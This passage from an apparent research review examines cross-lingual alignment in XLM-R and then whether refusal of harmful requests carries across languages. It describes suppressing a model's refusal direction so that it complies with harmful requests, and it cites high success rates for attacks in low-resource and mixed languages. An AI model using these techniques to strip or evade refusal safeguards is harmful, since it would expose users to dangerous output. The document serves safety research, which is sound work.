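Other studies found less benefit from alignment, including two that Veitsman, Liu and Schütze describe in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026). Wu and Dredze, in *Do Explicit Alignments Robustly Improve Multilingual Encoders?* (2020), found inconsistent gains once they accounted for model size and random variation between training runs. Gaschi and colleagues (2023), whose correlations had favoured alignment, found that fine-tuning on a task can undo some of the alignment, especially when the task is to label individual words. Aligning a model sometimes lowered its scores on such tasks.

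The Othello experiments gave a similar warning for next-word models, since shared names aligned the invented languages without producing transfer.

### Seven ways to align XLM-R

Veitsman and colleagues ran the most systematic of these tests. They trained the base version of XLM-R, which has 270 million parameters, on parallel sentences in one of four language pairs: German–English, English–Kazakh, Japanese–Kazakh or Korean–Kazakh. Each pair had about 100,000 sentences, except English–Kazakh, which had 80,000. They used three training objectives, alone and in every combination, which gave seven versions for each language pair and 28 models in all.

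The sentence-level loss pulls translations together and pushes other sentences apart. If *z<sub>k</sub>* is the vector of a sentence, *z<sub>k′</sub>* is the vector of its translation and *s* is cosine similarity, the loss for that sentence is:

−ln [ exp(*s*(*z<sub>k</sub>*, *z<sub>k′</sub>*)) / Σ<sub>*j*≠*k*</sub> exp(*s*(*z<sub>k</sub>*, *z<sub>j</sub>*)) ]

The sum covers all the other sentences in the batch, in both languages. The loss falls as the original becomes more similar to its translation than to these other sentences. Because they include unrelated sentences in the same language as the original, the loss rewards strong alignment as well as weak alignment.

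The token-level loss is cruder. It combines all the words of a sentence and its translation into one set, then pulls a token's vector towards the words in that set and away from other words. It doesn't specifically match "dog" with "hond", because the set also contains "barked" and "postman". The third loss is the gap-filling task XLM-R was originally trained on. It is a useful control because it trains the model further on the new text without an objective that pulls translations together.

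Next, Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned the models on English examples of two tasks, labeling each word's part of speech and identifying the topic of a sentence. They tested the models in German, Spanish, Persian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kazakh, Korean and Russian. In one set of tests they fine-tuned the whole model, and in the other they froze the encoder and trained only the final classification layer, so the aligned hidden states did not change.

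Without alignment training, XLM-R identified the topic correctly 72% of the time with a frozen encoder and 88% with full fine-tuning. For parts of speech, the figures were 63% and 72%. The table shows how much each combination of losses changed these scores, in percentage points. The figures are averages over the four language pairs, calculated from published results rounded to whole points.

| Losses | Topic, frozen encoder | Topic, full fine-tuning | Parts of speech, frozen encoder | Parts of speech, full fine-tuning |
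|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap-filling | −0.8 | +0.3 | +8.5 | +0.5 |
| Token | −13.3 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| Token and gap-filling | −3.5 | 0.0 | +7.0 | +0.5 |
| Sentence | +12.3 | −0.3 | +2.3 | +1.3 |
| Sentence and gap-filling | +12.3 | +0.3 | +3.8 | +1.5 |
| Sentence and token | +11.3 | −0.8 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| All three | +11.5 | 0.0 | −2.5 | +2.0 |

Every version with the sentence-level loss improved topic classification by 10 to 15 points when the encoder was frozen. Alignment therefore brought the frozen encoder close to the 88% that the original model reached with full fine-tuning. When those versions were fully fine-tuned too, their scores were within a point of the original model's.

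With the encoder frozen, gap-filling alone gave the best part-of-speech results. Adding the sentence-level loss reduced the gain from 8.5 points to 3.8, although the same loss helped on the other task. With full fine-tuning, the sentence-level loss seemed to help slightly, but most of the differences are too small to distinguish from variation between runs. Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned each model three times but trained only one aligned model for each combination of objectives and language pair, so the true uncertainty is larger than their published margins.

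Used on its own, the token-level loss harmed performance the most. With a frozen encoder, it lowered topic accuracy by 20 points in the English–Kazakh models and by 18 in the Korean–Kazakh ones. This is probably because pulling each token towards a whole set of words blurs the differences between those words. The result is therefore weak evidence about methods that match each word with its own translation.

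### Would an alignment score have predicted these results?

Veitsman and colleagues conclude that neither embedding similarity nor retrieval reliably predicts task performance, but their data only partly supports this. Retrieval did detect the damage from the token-level loss. The share of sentences whose translation was among the five nearest neighbours fell by 67 percentage points for Kazakh and English and by 49 for Japanese and English. Average cosine similarity reflected the damage much less, falling by only 0.03 for Kazakh and English.

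Retrieval scores predicted task performance poorly for the other versions. For Kazakh and English, gap-filling alone raised retrieval by 4 points and the sentence-level loss alone raised it by 6. But with a frozen encoder, gap-filling lowered topic accuracy by 0.8 points, while the sentence-level loss raised it by 12.3. Token-level training combined with gap-filling lowered retrieval by 3 points but raised part-of-speech accuracy by 7.

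It is also unclear how much of the topic gain is cross-lingual transfer. The Korean–Kazakh models never saw English during alignment, but with the sentence-level loss they gained 11 to 13 points across the nine test languages after training on English examples. Aligning two languages might also align others. Or the sentence-level loss may train XLM-R to put more of a sentence's meaning into its averaged vector, which would help a frozen classifier in every language, including English. English isn't among the nine test languages, so the published scores can't distinguish between these explanations. If English accuracy also rose by about 12 points, most of the gain would come from better sentence vectors rather than better transfer.

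### Do conflicting gradients explain the missing gains?

Veitsman and colleagues suggest that alignment and the later task sometimes require opposite changes to the model. To test this, they compared gradients. A gradient lists how quickly a loss would rise if each of the model's parameters increased slightly, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If *g*<sub>align</sub> and *g*<sub>task</sub> are the gradients of the two losses, a small alignment step of size *η* changes the task loss by approximately:

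−*η* ‖*g*<sub>align</sub>‖ ‖*g*<sub>task</sub>‖ cos *θ*

Here *θ* is the angle between the gradients. If the cosine is positive, the alignment step also helps the task, and if it is negative, the step harms the task. At a cosine of zero, the gradients are at right angles and the step has almost no effect on the task. At 0.12, the alignment step helps about 12% as much as a step of the same length taken to improve the task directly.

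In the four models trained only on the sentence-level loss, the cosine with that loss was between 0.12 and 0.18 for topic classification and between −0.10 and −0.01 for part-of-speech tagging. Most of the other values were also close to zero. Veitsman and colleagues conclude that a sentence task can often reuse what a model learns from sentence-level alignment, while a word-labelling task more often competes with it. They argue that this compatibility describes the effects of alignment better than closeness between languages does.

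This explanation fits the difference between the tasks, but not the lack of gains under full fine-tuning. Fully fine-tuned models gained nothing from alignment, even though topic classification and the sentence-level loss had the most compatible gradients. A simpler explanation is that these models had little room to improve, because full fine-tuning on English already let XLM-R classify 88% of sentences correctly in other languages. Consistent with this, Li and Murray found that fine-tuning mT5 on English classification tasks made its representations of different languages more similar without any alignment objective.

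Gradient similarity also predicts accuracy poorly across the 28 models. Its correlation with the change in accuracy after full fine-tuning, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.2 for topics and 0.1 for parts of speech. The correlation for parts of speech rises to 0.4 without one outlier, the German–English model trained with the sentence-level and token-level losses. That model's cosine of −0.78 for parts of speech would mean severe conflict, but its accuracy improved slightly. All of these correlations are less precise because the published accuracy changes are rounded.

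Another limit is that Veitsman and colleagues measured the gradients after each model had finished fine-tuning. A gradient describes only the effect of a very small step from that point, so the two objectives may have conflicted more, or less, while the model was still learning the task. A stronger test would measure the gradients throughout fine-tuning, then remove the conflicting part of each update to see whether accuracy improves.

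### When does closer alignment help?

Alignment is most likely to improve transfer when a task needs the same answer for a sentence and its translation, as topic classification does. It is also more likely to help when developers add only a small classifier to a frozen model, because the classifier must use the representations as they are. Further alignment will probably help much less when developers can fine-tune the whole model, at least with an encoder that already transfers well. A language that starts with very poor alignment might benefit more, but Veitsman and colleagues report averages over nine languages, which can hide such gains.

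Alignment between whole sentences helps less with tasks that label individual words. Deshpande and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 for part-of-speech tagging, which suggests that alignment between individual words may be more useful there, but no experiment described here increases word alignment alone. For writing tasks, a model has to keep languages distinct in the layers near its output, so developers should check which language it answers in as well as its alignment score.

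We might expect alignment to also help a model learn from examples in a prompt, because its parameters stay unchanged, much like those of a frozen encoder. However, Philippy and colleagues report only correlations.

None of the six studies with results in this section trained models on code-switched text. Deshpande and colleagues used ordinary pretraining, as did the developers of BLOOM, while Veitsman and colleagues used parallel sentences with losses designed to align them. Code-switched training may have different effects because it changes what a model learns about words and contexts and usually has no separate alignment objective. Rooryck's small code-switched models improved greatly at retrieval and very little on benchmarks, but those benchmarks hardly tested transfer.

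The SynCS experiment comes closest to a direct test. The model trained on synthetic code-switching had a higher MEXA score and better transfer to Chinese than the model trained on extra Chinese documents, as we would expect if code-switching improved transfer by aligning the languages. But the experiment compares only two models, and the code-switched model also learned Chinese words in contexts translated from English, which could have independently raised its MEXA score and improved its transfer.

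## Does closer alignment predict that refusal carries across languages?

No study described here compares general alignment scores with refusal rates. Refusal depends largely on a single direction in a model's hidden states, so it may differ between two languages even when their general alignment scores are high. The available evidence concerns this refusal direction and training that strengthens refusal in several languages.

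### The refusal direction

To find the direction, researchers give a model harmful and harmless requests and record its hidden state at one layer, usually for one of the last tokens before the answer. In a language *ℓ*, the refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

*r<sub>ℓ</sub>* = mean hidden state for harmful requests − mean hidden state for harmless requests

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that, in English, suppressing this direction made models answer harmful requests and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

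To compare two languages, researchers compute the cosine between their directions, cos(*r*<sub>en</sub>, *r<sub>ℓ</sub>*), which equals 1 if harmfulness shifts the hidden states the same way in both. They can also score a single request *x* by how far its hidden state *h*(*x*) lies along the English direction:

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *r*<sub>en</sub> / ‖*r*<sub>en</sub>‖

The cosine does not measure how far harmfulness shifts the states, which is a serious omission if the model refuses only when the shift is large enough.

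### How two aligned requests can get different answers

In an invented example, each of a model's hidden states has three numbers. The first two represent the topic, and the model refuses any request for which the third is above 0.5.

| Request | English | Tajik translation |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 0, 1.0) | (1, 0, 0.3) |
| Harmless, on another topic | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

The cosine between the harmful request and its translation is:

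(1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1.0 × 0.3) / (√2 × √1.09) = 1.3 / 1.476 ≈ 0.88

The harmful requests have a cosine of 0 with the harmless ones, so each sentence retrieves its own translation. P@1 is 100%, the MEXA score is 1, and the languages are even strongly aligned. But the model refuses only the English request, because its value of 1.0 is above the threshold and the translation's 0.3 is below it.

Comparing refusal directions would also miss the problem. Suppose a harmless request on the same topic as the harmful one has the hidden state (1, 0, 0) in both languages. The difference between the two requests is then (0, 0, 1.0) in English and (0, 0, 0.3) in Tajik, and these vectors have a cosine of 1. The model also separates the two requests in Tajik, since any threshold between 0 and 0.3 on the third coordinate would tell them apart. It fails to refuse in Tajik because harmfulness shifts the hidden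 state only 30% as far as it does in English.

A retrieval test would detect this if its candidates included harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones. The harmful Tajik request has a cosine of 0.96 with the harmless English request on the same topic but 0.88 with its own translation, so retrieval from Tajik to English would fail. The usual collections of parallel sentences were not designed to include pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests.

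### Is the direction the same in every language?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages and found that the refusal directions in different languages were roughly parallel. When they suppressed the English direction, models complied with far more harmful requests in the other languages too. Suppressing directions from German, Chinese and Thai had much the same effect, with compliance close to or above 90% in most languages. Strengthening the English direction reduced compliance in Gemma 2 9B to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

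The result applies mainly to "safety-aligned" languages, in which a model already refuses reliably. Yoruba was the only clear exception among the 14 languages, with models complying with 57% to 83% of harmful requests. Before computing each language's direction, Wang and colleagues also discarded harmful requests that the model did not lean towards refusing. This gives a cleaner estimate of the direction but leaves out many of the requests on which refusal fails.

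A later study, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the experiment to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The Belarusian refusal direction was close to the English one. The Bashkir direction had a cosine similarity of about −0.01 with the English direction at the layer used for the comparison, and the Tajik direction also diverged widely.

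The next table shows what happened when the direction from one language was suppressed and the model was tested in another. Each figure is the share of the model's refusals that disappeared, calculated from the published compliance rates:

share = (compliance afterwards − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

A negative figure means that the model refused more often than before.

| Source of the direction | Tested in English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
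|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.26 | −1.30 | −0.93 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction worked in every language, while the Bashkir and Tajik directions didn't work even in their own. The study concludes that directions from such poorly protected languages don't reliably affect refusal in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, whose direction removed 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English. The last two columns are less reliable because the model refused only 12% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 8% in Tajik to begin with. For example, the 0.13 for the Belarusian direction in Bashkir reflects a change of less than two percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

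The cosine similarity of two directions can't fully predict transfer, because it is the same whichever language comes first, while transfer can differ. The English direction removed 81% of Bashkir refusals, but the Bashkir direction removed 1% of English ones. One possible reason is that the model rarely refuses in Bashkir, so the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect something other than refusal, such as the requests' topics.

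The cosine similarity also depends on the layer. The comparison used layer 30, but the Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction around layers 20 to 25. A low cosine at one layer therefore doesn't show that the languages share nothing.

### How much of the English signal remains?

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, used a measure that includes the size of the shift. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on literal translations of harmful requests into Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, and on versions that native speakers had adapted to local culture. Their measure is:

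retained signal = (*r*<sub>en</sub> · *r<sub>ℓ</sub>*) / (*r*<sub>en</sub> · *r*<sub>en</sub>) = cos(*r*<sub>en</sub>, *r<sub>ℓ</sub>*) × ‖*r<sub>ℓ</sub>*‖ / ‖*r*<sub>en</sub>‖

In the invented example, the cosine is 1 and the Tajik shift is 0.3 times as long as the English one, so the retained signal is 30%. The table shows the results for literal translations at layer 16.

| Language | Llama | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
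|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | −7.4% | 2.1% | −1.2% |
| Hausa | −1.6% | −0.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 5.8% | 3.7% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10% of the English signal. Its cosine was 0.46, so the Swahili shift was about 0.59 times as long as the English one. A negative figure means harmful requests scored slightly lower along the English direction than harmless ones.

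Oppong and colleagues also report cosines of 0.95 to 0.996 between the directions for literal and culturally adapted requests in the same language, so these figures are not evidence of alignment with English. Both directions are measured from the same harmless requests, which raises the cosine, so the figures are also weak evidence of how well the model understands either version.

### Recognising harm without refusing

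The low retained signal suggests that models barely represent harmfulness in these languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B in 23 languages, grouped by their share of a large web archive. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in the ten best-resourced languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in the six least-resourced languages, which include Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba.

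They computed a single direction from the ten best-resourced languages and checked how well it separated harmful from harmless requests in the others. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including many in which the model rarely refused.

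In the least-resourced languages, the harmful requests scored lower along the direction, much as in the invented example. AUC doesn't measure such a shift, since it depends only on the order of the scores. The models apparently had some information about harmfulness but often did not refuse.

Both studies cover Swahili and Amharic in Llama and Qwen2.5 models of similar size, but their results are hard to reconcile. Oppong's group found that harmful Amharic requests score lower on average than harmless ones in Llama, which should normally put AUC at or below 0.5. The choice of layer might explain some of the difference in Llama, where Aziz and colleagues used layer 10. It is a less likely cause in Qwen2.5, where they used layer 15 and Oppong's group used layer 16.

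The choice of requests may matter more. Aziz and colleagues took harmful instructions from collections built to test safety and harmless ones from a collection of everyday tasks. The two sets therefore also differ in topic and style, which may explain some of the high AUC. Oppong's group used questions from another dataset and a direction derived from English alone. Running both analyses on the same requests would show whether the models or the data account for the disagreement.

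Aziz and colleagues then tried to repair refusal without retraining. They used a small classifier, calibrated on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language, to determine whether to strengthen or suppress the direction for each new request. Across the six least-resourced languages, refusal of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while wrongful refusals rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Refusal of harmful requests can therefore improve without training to bring languages closer together.

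After the repair, both models still answered some harmful requests. In Qwen, the classifier had recognised 68% of these requests as harmful, but strengthening the direction was not enough to make the model refuse them. In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of the requests that the model still answered.

### Do these measures predict refusal rates?

The four studies measure different things, and only one of the four reports how often models refuse harmless requests.

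| Work | Models | Measure of shared refusal signal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B | Directions roughly parallel in 14 languages | English 90–99.6%; Yoruba 17–43% |
| *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* | Qwen2.5-14B | Belarusian close to English; Bashkir cosine about −0.01 | English 95%; Belarusian 75%; Bashkir 12%; Tajik 8% |
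| Oppong and colleagues | Llama, Mistral, Qwen2.5 | Under 10% of English signal in 11 of 12 cases | About a 1% probability of a standard refusal phrase |
| Aziz and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 2 9B | AUC above 0.85 in most of 23 languages | Best-resourced 87.9%; least-resourced 43.9% |

Two of the studies also used the silhouette score to measure how cleanly harmful and harmless requests separate. For each request, *a* is its average distance to the others in its own group, and *b* is its average distance to the other group. The score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, averaged over all requests. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart.

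If clean separation produced refusal, languages with higher silhouette scores should have lower compliance with harmful requests. The correlation would then be close to −1. These are the correlations calculated from the published figures, with five languages per model:

| Model | Languages | Correlation of separation with compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English, German, Thai, Yoruba, Chinese | 0.00 |
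| Qwen2.5-7B | The same five | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | The same five | −0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | English, Belarusian, Yoruba, Tajik, Bashkir | −0.91 |

Separation predicts compliance well in two models and not at all in the other two. In Llama, Yoruba has a higher silhouette score than German (0.32 against 0.22), but the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to harmful requests that cluster tightly but are not well separated from harmless ones. The score also covers every dimension of the hidden states, most of which may be unrelated to refusal. Five languages are too few to estimate any of these correlations precisely.

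The African-language results give no clearer pattern. Hausa retained almost none of the English signal, but models gave standard refusal phrases a probability of 3.6% in Hausa, compared with about 0.2% in each of the other three languages. This measure of refusal misses refusals in unexpected words or in another language, and it falls when a model writes incoherently. However, native speakers who read the outputs found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili, which retained the most English signal.

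Measured refusal rates depend on who or what judges the answers. Wang's and Aziz's groups tested the same three models on 572 harmful Yoruba requests. Going by Wang's compliance figures, Qwen2.5-7B refused 26% of them and Gemma 43%, while Aziz's group reports 43.5% and 66.6%. Wang's group translated the answers into English and used a safety classifier. Aziz's group used GPT-4o-mini, which tended to overcount refusals when they checked it against human judgments.

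### Training on translated refusals

Correlations can't show whether aligning a model's representations across languages would make it refuse more consistently. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, came closer to testing this by training models on harmful requests and safe answers in several languages. They first looked for each model's safety neurons, small parts of its attention layers that strongly affect its output on harmful requests but not on ordinary ones. Some of these neurons had this effect in both English and another language.

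Languages that shared more safety neurons with English tended to be better protected. Disabling the shared neurons raised the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model fulfils) by 6 to 12 percentage points in languages other than English, compared with at most 1.4 points for the same number of random neurons. The shared neurons therefore contribute to refusal, but the link between sharing more neurons and being better protected could also reflect how much training text each language has.

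Zhang and colleagues then translated 802 harmful English requests and their safe answers into other languages. They trained the model on the English and translated versions together, updating only the English safety neurons, which hold about 0.5% of its parameters. The table shows the average attack success rate on MultiJail, a multilingual safety test.

| Training | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
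|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 19.9% | 31.5% |
| English examples only | 23.5% | 21.7% | 11.0% |
| Translated pairs, random neurons | 5.1% | 19.5% | 13.1% |
| Translated pairs, English safety neurons | 1.6% | 8.8% | 2.2% |
| Full training of all parameters | 8.8% | 9.3% | 3.8% |

More English safety training helped Llama but made Gemma considerably worse. Adding translations made the results much more reliable. Choosing which neurons to update also helped, although updating random ones produced about 60% of the full improvement in Gemma and Llama.

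The most relevant test for transfer left one language out of the training data. Llama's attack success rate still fell in every omitted language, for example from 72.9% to 15.2% in Bengali and from 19.4% to 7.6% in Thai on MultiJail. The size of the Bengali drop is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives a starting rate of 65.7%, and *Who Bridges Safety?* gives 49.5% for the same model and test. Some comparison rows in Zhang's paper also show identical figures for different models or tests. Refusal in Bengali probably did improve, though, because the final rate is far below all three starting rates.

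*Who Bridges Safety?* applies the same idea to connections between neurons in successive layers. After training on translated pairs, the model used more of these safety pathways for the other languages, and the activity of the pathways shared with English became more consistent across languages. Training Gemma 2 9B with each of five languages left out in turn still reduced the average attack success rate in the omitted language from 10.1% to 3.9%. Safety training can therefore carry over to a language it doesn't include, at least when it covers several others.

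Both studies found more overlap and better refusal after the same training, but this doesn't show that the overlap caused the better refusal. The models saw safe answers in many languages and could have learned directly to refuse harmful requests. A useful control would include the same number of refusals in each language, but for different harmful requests, so that no request appeared with its translation. If refusal improved as much with this training, matching the representations of individual requests across languages would be unnecessary.

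The overlap also covers only the parts of the model that respond to harmful requests, so it doesn't measure whether ordinary sentences became more similar to their translations. Neither paper's main results include translation retrieval, a cosine gap or CKA between languages. The papers provide evidence that safety-related processing became more similar across languages, but they don't test whether general alignment improves refusal.

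### Lower attack success can hide wrongful refusals

A model can lower its attack success rate by refusing more requests of every kind, so the rate alone can be misleading. With an existing steering method that Aziz and colleagues adapted for comparison, Llama refused 89% of harmful requests in the six least-resourced languages but also 88% of harmless ones. Even without steering, Qwen2.5-7B refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba. A reader who saw only the first figure might conclude that the model had partly learned to refuse harmful requests in Yoruba.

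Zhang and colleagues tested their trained models on school maths and general knowledge, and the scores barely changed. This rules out blanket refusal, but these tests contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. *Who Bridges Safety?* also used a dedicated test for wrongful refusals, but its main results don't include the figures.

### Could better alignment weaken refusal?

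Another approach adds a term to safety training that penalises the model for representing a request and its translation differently. Aziz and colleagues cite two 2026 methods with such representation-consistency objectives, one by Bu and colleagues and one by Yang and colleagues. This approach is closer to the alignment objectives that Veitsman's group tested on ordinary tasks, but it is applied to safety.

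In the invented example, a consistency term alone would not guarantee refusal. Training could bring the English state (1, 0, 1.0) and the Tajik state (1, 0, 0.3) together at (1, 0, 0.65), and the model would then refuse both requests. But if the English state moved further than the Tajik one and they met at (1, 0, 0.4), the model would refuse neither, even though the cosine would again be 1. To avoid this, developers could keep refusal examples in the training data or hold the English states in place while the states for other languages move.

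This is a reason for caution about code-switched training on ordinary text, which contains no refusals. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, cites 2025 experiments by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning safety-trained models on new or invented languages weakened their safety, even though the data were harmless. The experiments show that teaching a chat model a language can make it less safe, but they don't show whether cross-language alignment rose, and changes unrelated to that alignment could have caused the damage.

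It can also be hard to tell new refusal behaviour from what a model learned earlier. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* addressed this by removing refusal from its models before training them on refusals in European languages. The same precaution would help in a study of code-switching, since most chat models already have extensive English safety training.

### The missing study of code-switched safety training

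A brief search found no study that trains a model on code-switched safety examples and reports both hidden-state alignment and refusal rates, including wrongful refusals. Such a study may exist, but the evidence described here doesn't establish that code-switched training makes refusal carry across languages.

Closer alignment might predict that refusal carries across languages. Training on mixed-language harmful requests followed by refusals would put foreign words in the same context as their English equivalents and teach the model how to respond. This training might also help against mixed-language attacks, which *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reports succeeded 67% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 40% against GPT-4 in one experiment. Those models are now old, and better resistance to mixed prompts would not necessarily improve refusal of harmful prompts written entirely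 in Tajik.

The closest result is from the small safety test by Yoo and colleagues, in which attacks in Korean succeeded almost as often after the code-switched curriculum as after unmixed training. But that curriculum contained no mixed-language safety examples, and Yoo and colleagues didn't measure hidden states.
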